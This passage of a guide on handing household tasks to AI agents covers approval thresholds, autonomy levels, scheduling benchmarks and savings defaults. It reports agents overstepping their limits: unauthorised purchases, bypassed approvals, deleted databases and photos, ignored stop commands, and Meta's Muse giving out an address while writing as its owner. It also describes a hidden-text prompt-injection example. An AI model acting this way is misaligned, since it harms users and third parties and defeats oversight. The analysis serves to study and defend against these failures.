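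The researchers also asked people who wanted at least some AI help how the system should do the task. Many described an agent that does the preparation and leaves the final decision to them. One person wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another, who wanted a subscription cancelled, asked only for proof that the agent had done it. But only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for the person. Since nobody prompted people to mention approval, the true share who want it is probably higher, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

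All of these results have two limits. The tasks were hypothetical, and people may change their minds after an agent books the wrong flight. The respondents also knew AI well: all had used it, 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and more than half used a chatbot or similar tool every day. Even so, their median offer for an automated version of a task was $5 a month, and 30% of offers were zero.

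### Sorting tasks with five questions

Feeling comfortable about handing over a task doesn't make a mistake any easier to fix. Advice for developers concentrates on the action itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for anything irreversible, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and closer scrutiny of actions that affect other people, cost a lot or are new to the agent. It also recommends a question whenever the agent is unsure what the user meant. Someone at home can't see how sure the model is, but can see whether its work is easy to check, and knows which tasks they would rather do themselves. Five questions cover most of what matters:

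1. Can the person undo it? Deleting a calendar hold takes a click. Other actions are reversible only for a while, such as a hotel booking with free cancellation until the day before, and then the person also has to notice the error in time.
2. What would an error cost? The answer should include fees, hours on the phone and lost places in a queue. A plausible bad case is a better guide than the typical one.
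3. Can the person check the result quickly? Anyone can compare the name, date and price on a ticket with what they asked for. Confirming that an insurance policy is the best available means repeating most of the search.
4. Does it affect other people? They never agreed to deal with the agent, and the person often can't reverse what happens to them.
5. Is doing it oneself part of its value? Some people enjoy planning a holiday, and a friend may care who wrote the letter.

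If doing a task personally is part of its value, the person should keep it and perhaps let the agent handle the preparation. If an error would be minor and easy to reverse, the agent can act alone and report afterwards. Actions with serious or irreversible consequences, and most actions that affect others, need the person's approval just before the agent commits to them. Approval works only if the person can judge the proposal quickly. If they can't, they should make more of the decisions themselves, earlier on.

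| Task | Can the person undo it? | Cost of an error | Quick to check? | Affects others? | Value in doing it oneself? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a tentative hold in one's own calendar | Yes | A few minutes | Yes | No | No | Agent acts alone |
| Listing bills and their due dates | Yes | A late fee if it misses one | Mostly | No | No | Agent acts alone, person spot-checks |
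| Cancelling an unused streaming subscription | Usually, by rejoining | Small, unless an old price is lost | Yes, with a confirmation | Perhaps the household | No | Person approves a list once, agent cancels and shows proof |
| Moving a dental appointment | Often not | A fee or a long wait | Yes | Yes | No | Agent asks before giving up the old slot |
| Buying a non-refundable flight | No | Hundreds of dollars | Yes | Fellow travellers | Sometimes | Agent asks before paying |
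| Choosing home insurance | Only for a short time, if at all | Possibly ruinous, and hidden until a claim | No | The household | No | Agent gathers quotes, person sets the criteria and chooses |
| Applying for a benefit | Slowly | Delayed, lost or reclaimed payments | Partly | The household | No | Agent fills in the form, person reads every answer and submits |
| Writing a condolence letter | No | Hurt feelings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Person writes it, agent finds the address |

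The answers vary between people and can change with small details. A refundable ticket makes booking a flight much safer to delegate, and a shared family account makes cancelling a subscription less safe. People may also overlook some of the questions if they go by instinct. In Wheeler's survey, with other factors held constant, people who thought a task mattered more to the well-being of those they cared about did not want noticeably less automation of it. The survey didn't cover effects on strangers, such as the next patient waiting for a dental slot.

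### How much the agent does on its own

Most of the arrangements in the table divide the task between the person and the agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five such divisions, each named after the role left to the person. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without the user's involvement. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their levels for companies assessing their own agents, and traces the idea of a scale to a much older ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely.

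Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a request for research on the economic effects of AI. The table applies the same levels to a household task.

| Person's role | Division of the work | Renewing car insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The person looks for quotes and asks the agent to summarise one policy |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the person can take over any part | The agent collects quotes while the person phones the current insurer |
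| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and knowledge | The agent asks how much of a claim the person could afford to pay, then searches |
| Approver | The agent makes the choices and stops only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | The agent picks a policy and asks for a yes before paying |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the person can only watch or switch it off | The agent renews the policy and records that it has done so |

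Consultants and approvers are easy to confuse because the agent asks both of them questions. In the research example, the agent asks a consultant what the report should look like, but asks an approver to confirm a format it has already chosen. An approver therefore sees one finished proposal, and the agent's choice becomes the default. Approval is usually enough for a flight on a fixed date, but it is weak protection for home insurance, because the person can't tell from the proposal what the agent left out. They would do better to say at the start what they need the policy to cover.

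Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weaker one can safely run alone on a simple, well-defined task. A household can therefore use one agent at several levels of autonomy. OpenAI's Dots already work roughly this way, with more freedom to do research than to buy things.

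To find the right level, Feng and colleagues suggest giving an agent a set of test tasks without help, then adding human involvement step by step until it passes often enough. With real bills and bookings, it is safer to start with more human involvement. A person can begin as a collaborator, count the agent's mistakes over a few weeks, and loosen control only for the kinds of task that go well.

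### When the agent should ask

Asking for approval also takes the user's attention. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out how software could weigh that interruption against the risk of acting without asking. His example was LookOut, a calendar assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

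Call that probability p. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants the help, and H the harm of acting when they don't, each compared with doing nothing. Acting is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which happens when p is above H / (H + B). If an unwanted calendar window is three times as annoying as a wanted one is helpful, LookOut should open one only when it is more than 75% sure that the user wants it.

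If the software can also ask the user, there are usually two thresholds, much like the "tell-me" and "do-it" settings in Pattie Maes's agents, and the software asks when p lies between them. Horvitz showed how to calculate such thresholds from the expected harms and benefits, so they can change with the situation. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so LookOut needs a higher p before it opens one.

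LookOut was uncertain about what its user wanted. Once a person has told an agent to book a flight, the goal is fairly clear, and the main uncertainty is whether the agent has the details right. Horvitz's reasoning carries over with four quantities:

- e, the probability that the action the agent is about to take is wrong
- c, the probability that the person would catch the error if asked
- L, the loss if the wrong action goes through
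- k, the cost of interrupting the person

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is e × L. If it asks, the person loses k to the interruption and still suffers the errors they miss, so the expected loss is k + e × (1 − c) × L. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss from errors by e × c × L, so the agent should act alone when that amount is less than k and ask when it is more.

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the person catches half of its errors when asked, and they value the attention each interruption takes at $1. For an action that could lose $15, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $15 = $0.15. That is less than $1, so the agent should act without asking. For a $400 flight, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $400 = $4, so the agent should ask. The expected loss prevented equals the $1 of attention when the possible loss is $100. The table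 shows how that break-even point moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Loss above which the agent should ask |
|---|---|
| None | $100 |
| The agent is wrong 10% of the time | $20 |
| The person catches 90% of errors | $56 |
| The person catches 10% of errors | $500 |
| The interruption costs $5, for example during a meeting | $500 |

The row for a 10% catch rate describes a person who approves almost everything unread. Asking this person about the $400 flight prevents an expected loss of only $0.80, so under the rule the agent should go ahead without asking. But each booking made without asking still carries an expected loss of $8, so the sensible response is to make the proposal easier to check, choose a refundable fare, or book the flight by hand.

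Nobody knows these quantities precisely, and the 2% error rate may be optimistic. If an agent made costly errors as often as the best agents fail EverydayBench tasks, the break-even loss would drop to about $4, and the agent should ask before doing nearly anything.

Standing instructions need a further adjustment because they can repeat the same mistake. A wrong $15 monthly payment adds up to $180 over a year if nobody notices. That is above the $100 break-even point, so the person should check the instruction carefully when setting it up, even if the individual payments don't justify a question.

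Some actions should need approval whatever the calculation's result. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the same kind of calculation to loss of privacy and the difficulty of reversing a mistake, but first rules out any external action that the user may not have authorised, though the agent may still ask for permission. It also treats severe losses separately from ordinary ones, which makes sense for a household with no savings, where losing $400 is far worse than 400 small interruptions.

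An agent that has been told to ask for approval should keep asking even when it is confident. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) had 30 people who knew AI systems well read records of agents at work over a simulated week. In one, a language student tells the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The agent asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking, at a free time and with no mistakes. Across the scenarios, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when agents went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, even though the results were correct. Trust rose by only 1.27 points when agents changed in the opposite direction. The participants were reading about someone else's agent, so the size of the effect in daily life is uncertain.

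Agents are also poor at guessing when people want to be asked. Oh and colleagues tested nine models in simulated households and workplaces. For each task, the simulated user wanted the agent to either prepare material, suggest an action or carry it out. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference 52.4% of the time. Newer models may do better, but when the researchers let GPT-5.6 Sol reason for longer, its work improved while its match with users' preferences soon stopped improving. It is safer to tell the agent which actions need approval than to wait for it to learn them.

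How disruptive an interruption is depends heavily on its timing. Even when checking the agent's work would take only ten minutes and clashed with nothing else, 64% of Oh's participants preferred the agent to do the work overnight and show it to them later. An agent could therefore save routine questions for one evening list and interrupt only when a price is about to expire or a place is about to be taken.

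In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If an agent planning a family trip gets the school holidays wrong, the flights, hotel and hire car will all be wrong too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out that Horvitz's model covers single decisions. They built one that places checks along a sequence of steps to minimise the total time a person spends confirming, finding errors and redoing work. In their experiment with 48 people, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The experiment did not measure money, and the time saved would probably shrink with an agent that makes fewer mistakes. For the family trip, one question about the dates before the search begins would provide most of the benefit of checking.

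How the agent words an approval request affects how often people catch mistakes. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that the request name the specific action and its key details, because a general "are you sure" gives the person nothing to check. For a flight, the request should show the passenger's name, the date, the airports, the total price and whether the fare is refundable. The paper also argues that developers should require approval for particular tools, such as payment, rather than let the model judge from the wording of a request whether an action is serious.

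People also differ in how often they want to be asked. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent for blind and low-vision users that pauses when the user has a choice to make. Participants liked the pauses, but some wanted to adjust how often the agent paused, and one wanted to know how confident it was in the options it suggested.

### What approval steps miss

An approval step helps only if the agent reaches it and stops. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. The incidents span 2016 to 2026 and involve chatbots, voice assistants and driving software as well as newer agents. The researchers used news reports of each case to sort what went wrong between the system and the people around it into 12 failure modes.

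They also coded how much the system did on its own. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user was involved in everything the system did. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the system took the lead while the user delegated, approved or watched. One incident can involve several failure modes, so the counts below add up to more than the 695 incidents.

| Failure mode | In plain terms | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
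|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or whom it speaks for | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | The user can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | It does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
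| Undetected failure | Nobody notices the error before it spreads | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The user sees the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | The user tries to stop it and can't | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or put right the harm | 22 | 20 |
| Behavioural drift | Its behaviour moves away from what the user wants | 43 | 13 |
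| Overextended authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People rely on it for support or judgement they used to supply themselves | 49 | 5 |

All 12 failure modes appear at both levels, but in different forms. When a student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The tool exceeded her request, but she could discard the picture. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, to find cheap eggs nearby, it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. An agent with permission only to search would have returned a list. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of a failure depends more often on how people deploy the model than on its competence: how much it does between points of human involvement, whether a person is involved before the consequential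 step, and whether anyone can undo the result.

The counts describe what journalists and database editors recorded, so they can't show how often each failure happens. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they found all 12 modes at both levels partly because they built the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. Their coding groups people who approve a plan in advance with people who read a summary afterwards. The data therefore show that harm occurs in several ways despite an approval step, but not how much the step reduces harm.

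Wang and colleagues identify four of those ways, and each has a household equivalent. The agent can skip the step, as Oh's imaginary language assistant did. The step can be missing for the action that matters, as with the shopping-cart holds that Meta's Muse kept renewing. The agent can inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to check its work. At Amazon, a coding agent took on an engineer's elevated access, got past a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in China offline for about 13 hours. At home, an agent with access to its owner's mailbox might be able to click the confirmation link that a shop sends to make sure a human agrees. Finally, the person can start approving requests without reading them, because people's attention fades with practice.

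Safer arrangements therefore also limit what the agent can do, give the person a way to stop it, and keep mistakes reversible. A written instruction is a weak limit because it is only one part of the text the model responds to, and the model may not follow it. A company founder told a coding agent from Replit to change nothing, and it deleted the company's live database anyway. A payment card that declines anything over $50 works even if the model ignores instructions. With the figures above, it also keeps the possible loss from each purchase below the $100 break-even point, so the agent can buy small things without asking.

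A running agent can be hard to stop. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source program, begin deleting her email in bulk. It kept going when she sent stop commands from her phone, and she had to end the process at her computer. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. Anyone who plans to run an agent while they are out should first test, on a harmless task, whether they can stop it from their phone.

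The means of undoing a mistake also have to be in place before it happens. In another incident, Anthropic's Claude Cowork reportedly deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. If there had been a separate backup that the agent couldn't reach, the photographs could have been restored. A backup doesn't help when the loss falls on someone else. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't put the member back when its user asked.

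Permissions also tend to outlast the task they were granted for. A person who lets an agent sign in to an insurer's website in March to compare renewal quotes has usually forgotten by June that the agent still has access. Removing that access once the policy is in place takes a minute and prevents mistakes that no approval step would have caught.

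## Calendars, bookings and messages to other people

Communication, which includes scheduling, came second in Wheeler's survey of what people would hand over. An agent that arranges a meeting has to read and answer the other person's messages and decide how much to tell that person about its owner.

Policy Horizons Canada's *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance*, a 2025 paper from the Canadian government's foresight centre, describes a hypothetical agent organising dinner between its user and a friend. The agent compares calendars with the friend's agent, creates a calendar entry, books the restaurant and orders a car. Any of these steps can go wrong, and some errors go unnoticed until only one of the two turns up at the restaurant.

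### Arranging a dinner, step by step

The agent starts by looking for evenings when its owner is free, but the calendar contains only part of the information it needs. *MASBench*, a test in which several agents have to find a common meeting time, blocks out sleep and meals on every calendar before adding other activities. Few people do that on their own calendars, so an agent may mistake an empty hour for a free one and offer dinner at six on a day when its owner collects a child from school at 5:45. The owner can catch the mistake by reading the proposal, but only if they remember the school run.

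An assistant also needs to respect the constraints it knows about, which is a separate skill. *SCHEDBench* (2026) tests this skill by giving models scheduling problems to solve without tools or code. A personal agent can instead check a proposed time with ordinary calendar software, which reliably detects overlaps, but only among the events somebody has entered.

To schedule a dinner, an agent has to rank the free evenings, usually by preferences its owner never stated. Someone may dislike going out the night before an early flight but have no reason to write that down. The agent can guess from past dinners, ask, or take the first gap. A bad guess is hard to spot because the dinner is in the calendar and nothing clashes. The owner may notice only after a few weeks of tiring evenings. The owner can prevent much of this by setting two or three rules at the start, such as no late dinners before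 a flight.

Then the agent proposes times. If it offers three evenings, it should hold all three until the friend answers, or it may book something else on one of them and have to withdraw the offer. If it offers one evening at a time, the exchange can take days. Sending the whole list of free evenings is quickest, but it shows the friend a good deal about how the owner lives.

If the friend replies that Thursday is difficult and suggests Friday at nine, agents tend to give in too easily. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents get good results for their users when arranging meetings and buying things. The models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed nearly all the tasks but often accepted poor meeting times or poor deals. Microsoft found that telling them to act in the user's best interest helped but was not enough.

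*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which trains small models to negotiate better, shows how to measure what the person loses. It scores an agreed time t as

score = (v(t) − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

where v(t) is how much the person values that time, and v_min and v_max are the values of the worst and best times. If the best evening is worth 1.0 to the owner, the worst 0.2 and the agreed one 0.4, the score is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A test that only asked whether a meeting took place would record a complete success. The formula has an oddity, though. Failing to agree also scores zero, the same as agreeing on the worst time, which makes sense for a routine call but not for dinner with a friend who is in town for three days. The training setup also gives the other side opposing preferences. Between friends, an agent that always wins the better evening is not doing its owner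 a favour.

To confirm a dinner, an agent has to make sure that the owner's calendar, the friend's calendar and the restaurant's booking all match. It may enter the dinner before the friend has agreed, or book the table for 7:00 when the friend has written down 7:30. If the booking page times out and the agent tries again, it may reserve two tables and sometimes pay two deposits. Sending everyone a short message that repeats the date, time and place catches most of these errors.

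Changes to an event cause trouble when other arrangements depend on it. If a friend cancels dinner, the agent has to cancel the table and the car, and perhaps tell a babysitter. If it updates only the calendar, the owner won't know the table is still booked until the restaurant charges a no-show fee. It helps to have the agent list every related arrangement in the calendar entry, so that both it and the owner can see what to undo.

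### How well models schedule, and what they reveal

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of agents arranging meetings with one another. Five agents each have a private calendar with 16 slots, containing movable errands and fixed commitments. They must arrange five meetings in sequence, each involving three agents. For each meeting, the agents exchange messages and then each update their own calendar. The meeting counts only if all three enter it in the same slot and every earlier meeting still matches across calendars.

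The researchers ran 90 of these tasks. In half of them, moving any errand carried the same penalty. In the other half, the penalty for some errands was two or three times as high as for others, just as moving a hospital appointment is more disruptive than moving a trip to the shops. For comparison, a program that could see all the calendars worked out the schedule with the lowest total penalty. The table shows the results for the tasks with varied penalties.

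| Model | Meetings arranged (%) | Avoidable cost | Unevenness of burden | What others learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77 | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |

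Lower is better in the last three columns. Avoidable cost is the disruption an agent's owner suffered beyond what the least disruptive schedule required, on a scale where moving the easiest errand counts as 1. Unevenness measures how far an agent's share of the extra disruption was from the group's average. The last column measures leakage. After every round, the researchers asked each agent how likely it was that each slot in the other calendars was occupied. Each estimate started at 50%, so becoming certain of the truth about one slot counted as 0.5. A second model that read the messages found more leakage than the agents reported, so the leakage figures are probably too low.

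Developers have released much stronger models since this test, so the failure rates of 16 to 23% are probably out of date. The groups also mixed models, so a good scheduler with poor partners would have lost points for their mistakes. GPT-5.4 Mini arranged about as many meetings as Llama 4 Maverick but caused six times as much avoidable disruption. Only 6.3% of its messages mentioned its own constraints or how disruptive a change would be for it, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so its partners had little idea which changes would be most disruptive.

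Zou and colleagues conclude that privacy can conflict with fairness when agents hide information their partners need. But Llama revealed even less than GPT-5.4 Mini and still had the lowest avoidable cost, which complicates that conclusion. What an agent discloses seems to matter a lot. It helps the other side to know that Thursday would be very hard to move, but they usually don't need to know why.

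The researchers found no case of an agent unnecessarily revealing a sensitive calendar label, such as an intake session at an eating disorder clinic. But the agents had been instructed not to share event details with people outside the meeting. The result shows that models can follow such a rule, but not how discreet they would be without one. Anyone who wants this discretion may need to give their own agent the rule explicitly.

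Zou and colleagues also tested older scheduling methods that use no language model. In one, every participant sends the organiser a number for how inconvenient each slot would be, and the organiser picks the slot with the lowest total. This method arranged every meeting with fewer messages than any of the models, and only Llama had less avoidable inconvenience. However, the organiser learns how inconvenient every slot is for everyone. Another method, set up to protect privacy, leaked nothing by the researchers' measure but arranged only 49% of the meetings. For a family, or for friends who don't mind sharing when they are busy, a shared calendar or a simple poll may therefore work better than several agents exchanging messages. Agents are more useful when the other side won't share a calendar, as with a plumber or a landlord.

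The test assumes that every agent tells the truth about its calendar. Real people, and agents working for them, can claim to be busier than they are to get the time they want.

### The Muse address case

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He wanted to see whether it could spare him the bargaining (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

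On a Saturday, a buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available and immediately got a yes. Muse agreed to a price, which Robb later called a lowball, and sent Usman the address. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times from Muse's report to Robb. Usman arrived at around 9:15 in the evening and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down, and at 9:38 Usman left and gave Robb a negative rating.

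Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, adds that Usman had brought his wife and daughter. An hour after he gave up, he received an apology from Robb's account saying Robb had "got tied up". Robb did not know about the sale, the price or the visit until Muse told him late that night.

David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, contacted Robb and said publicly that in similar reports Muse had consistently turned out to be following direct instructions and asking correctly for permission. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026) pointed out on 28 September, in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, that Robb's screenshots could not show whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used ones he had already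 given.

Much of the explanation came after Robb reviewed the activity with Meta. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, he had given Muse the address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. That permission covered a reply template containing the address. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb says Meta intends to make the prompt clearer.

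Meta and Robb could both be right about this. The permission covered sending Marketplace replies, but the danger came from what the reply said. "Still available" and a home address go out through the same tool, so a rule that requires approval for certain tools, as *Designing for Doubt* recommends, wouldn't distinguish between them. Sharing a home address can't be undone, so one more question would have been well worth the interruption. A cruder protection is to withhold the address from the agent until there is a sale to approve.

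Muse told Robb that it had wrongly treated the pickup location and the automatic replies as permission to share his address, and wrote, "I never asked for consent." That is hard to reconcile with Meta's finding. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text and can be as wrong as its reports on finished tasks, so Muse's account doesn't settle the matter.

Robb afterwards told Muse to stop giving out his address, then asked friends to test it. By his account, it gave the address to five of them. A confusing permission screen might explain the first disclosure, but it can't explain why Muse kept giving out the address after Robb told it to stop. Robb and Usman eventually made amends.

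### Hostile text in messages

Robb's friends got his address by asking. A person with worse intentions could try to give the agent orders through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in an email, a web page or a calendar invitation. The model may then follow the instruction as though its owner had written it, because it receives the owner's request and the outside message as parts of one text and can follow the wrong parts.

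Suppose the restaurant's confirmation includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, that AI assistants must forward the latest email from the user's bank to verify the booking. The user would see an ordinary confirmation, but the assistant would also read the hidden instruction.

A chatbot that falls for this while summarising a pasted email produces a bad summary, but an agent connected to the mailbox can send the bank's email. The risk comes from combining text written by strangers, access to private information, and the power to act. The personal agents now on sale combine all three by design. When Muse launched, the reporter Katie Paul wrote that it can connect to apps for email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and the smart home, though users choose which ones.

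Scheduling makes the problem harder because honest messages contain requests too. When a friend writes "Can we make it Friday?", the agent should act on it. A rule to ignore every request in incoming mail would stop the attack, but it would also make the agent useless for arranging dinner. The agent has to judge which requests a friend or a restaurant could reasonably make, and an attacker can try to fool that judgement.

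Developers train models to distrust instructions from outside, and use separate software to screen incoming text for attacks. They also limit what an agent can do on its own, which reduces the damage when an attack gets through. For example, OpenAI limits its agent to read-only tools for research nobody requested. Meta describes separate checks before Muse sends email or makes purchases, according to EconoTimes. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can restrict a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. But a standing permission like Robb's removes the check from every message of that type, including any that an attacker causes the agent to send.

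Developers have reported progress in making models resist these attacks, but in late 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic warned that the problem remained unsolved. Even a low success rate is a concern, because an attacker can send the same email to many agents. If it worked on one agent in 1,000, sending it to 100,000 agents would compromise 100.

The owner can also help by setting up a separate email address for bookings. To arrange dinners, the agent needs a calendar and a way to send messages, but not access to the mailbox that receives bank statements and password resets. The separate address is best set up at the start, because withdrawing access later doesn't erase what the agent has already seen. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that there is "no taking back" such data.

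### Telling people they are dealing with software

Usman told the Guardian that he thought he was talking to Robb the whole time. According to Bot Mutiny, Robb had wrongly assumed that Muse's messages would carry an AI label, because Meta owns Marketplace, Messenger and Muse. Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, makes it obvious that people are talking to a machine, but Muse wrote as Robb. The email assistants of the 2010s also used human-sounding names.

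The best reason for telling people that software wrote a message is that they act on what they read. If Usman had known that software had agreed the sale and sent him the address, he might have asked to hear from Robb before bringing his family. People also decide what to reveal based on who they think will read it. A friend who explains that she has to cancel because of a miscarriage thinks she is telling one person, and may not want an AI company's system to store that information. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, raises this concern about users' friends, relatives and contacts, whose details can be stored in Muse's memory although they never signed up for it.

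Labels have drawbacks too. If every calendar invitation carried one, people would soon stop reading the labels. Some messages don't need one, since nobody minds that software sends a dentist's reminders. Some recipients might also take a labelled message less seriously, which gives users a reason to leave the label off. A reasonable compromise is to disclose the agent whenever the other person might travel, spend money or confide something because of the message, and always to answer truthfully if they ask. An agent writing as its owner also shouldn't say where the owner is or how they feel unless the owner has confirmed it. Policy Horizons Canada expects new social norms to develop about when people may delegate their messages and when others expect to reach them directly.

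### Messages that lose their worth

Some messages may be wrong to delegate even if the recipient knows. The philosopher Evan Selinger made this argument in the 2010s about apps that sent affectionate texts to a user's partner on a schedule. One of them, BroApp, was meant to give men more time with their friends. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher separates two objections in Selinger's work and replies to both.

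The first objection is that such messages are deceptive, because "I miss you" should come from someone who is missing the other person. Danaher finds this weak because some deception, such as a white lie, can be good for a relationship, and automating a message doesn't by itself make it deceptive. He imagines dictating several loving messages on Monday and having a phone assistant send them at random times during the week. If he means what he dictated, the assistant is only delivering his real feelings.

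That reply fits current agents less well than it fitted the apps of 2018. Danaher's imaginary user wrote the words and knew they would go out, whereas a current agent can write and send a message without its owner knowing. The apology to Usman, for example, said that Robb was sorry and had been tied up, but Robb didn't yet know there was anything to be sorry for. By Danaher's own test, the message could not convey Robb's true feelings, because he had none about the event.

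Selinger's second objection is that some messages matter because the sender is thinking of the recipient at that moment. A partner who receives "thinking of you" may value the thought far more than the words. If software sends the message instead, that thought is missing, even if every word is true. Danaher takes this objection much more seriously than the first and calls it about as close to an in-principle objection to AI assistants as one is likely to get.

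His main reply is that it applies only where the value of an act lies mostly in doing it with immediate, conscious intention. Most life administration isn't like that. A restaurant needs to know how many people are coming and a school needs the form back by Friday, but neither benefits from a parent's personal attention to the wording.

Messages are difficult to delegate when they both arrange something and affect a relationship. Moving a dinner for the third time is a scheduling task, but it also shows the friend how much the dinner matters. An agent can find the new date and draft the practical part, while its owner writes a one-sentence apology. Writing the apology takes about a minute and makes the owner notice that they have put the friend off three times.

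## Paying bills, shopping and saving

People handed money tasks to machines long before AI agents existed. Payroll systems put part of each wage into a pension, and banks pay the electricity company every month, both following the simplest kind of standing instruction. Because payroll and billing systems keep years of records, economists know much more about how these instructions turn out than anyone yet knows about agents.

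### Saving by default

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement plan that takes contributions out of pay. Workers traditionally had to sign up for it. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs up new workers at a set rate, such as 3% of pay, and anyone who doesn't want to contribute has to opt out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a pioneering study of this in 2001. They and many later researchers found that automatic enrolment greatly increases the share of employees who contribute, and modestly increases the average amount.

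Some of those employees would have joined later anyway. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, charts participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment. About 25% were contributing after one month, 55% after two and 80% after 20. A study that stops after the first year therefore credits the default with saving that people would soon have started themselves.

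Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, measured how much of the effect on savings remained in the long run. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both, between 2005 and 2011. The new rules applied only to new employees, so they could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant share of pay that would have produced the same savings, counting employer contributions and subtracting cash withdrawals.

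Extrapolating from the first year, in the way the early studies suggest, gives an average increase in saving of 2.6% of income, but the full calculation gives 0.6%. On a salary of $50,000, the increase is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

Much of the difference comes from people changing jobs. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, 42% of new employees leave their employer within two years. Leavers often lose some of the employer's contributions because they haven't stayed long enough to keep them. In the firms that Choi and colleagues studied, leavers took 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. The yearly increases also achieved less than expected, because only 43% of employees in a larger sample of 21 plans accepted the first one.

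Nine firms are a small sample, and the long-run figure assumes that people who leave behave the same way in their next job. But the result is useful to anyone setting up an agent, because some of the savings are lost through paperwork that an agent could handle. An American employer may pay out a balance below $1,000 in cash unless the departing worker asks to move it to another retirement account. The new employer's plan may also start the worker at the lowest contribution rate again. Choi and colleagues suggest systems that carry the old rate over to the new job. An agent that knows its owner has changed jobs could prepare the forms to move the balance and restore the old rate, although nobody seems to have tested how much that would save.

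### Bills that nobody reads

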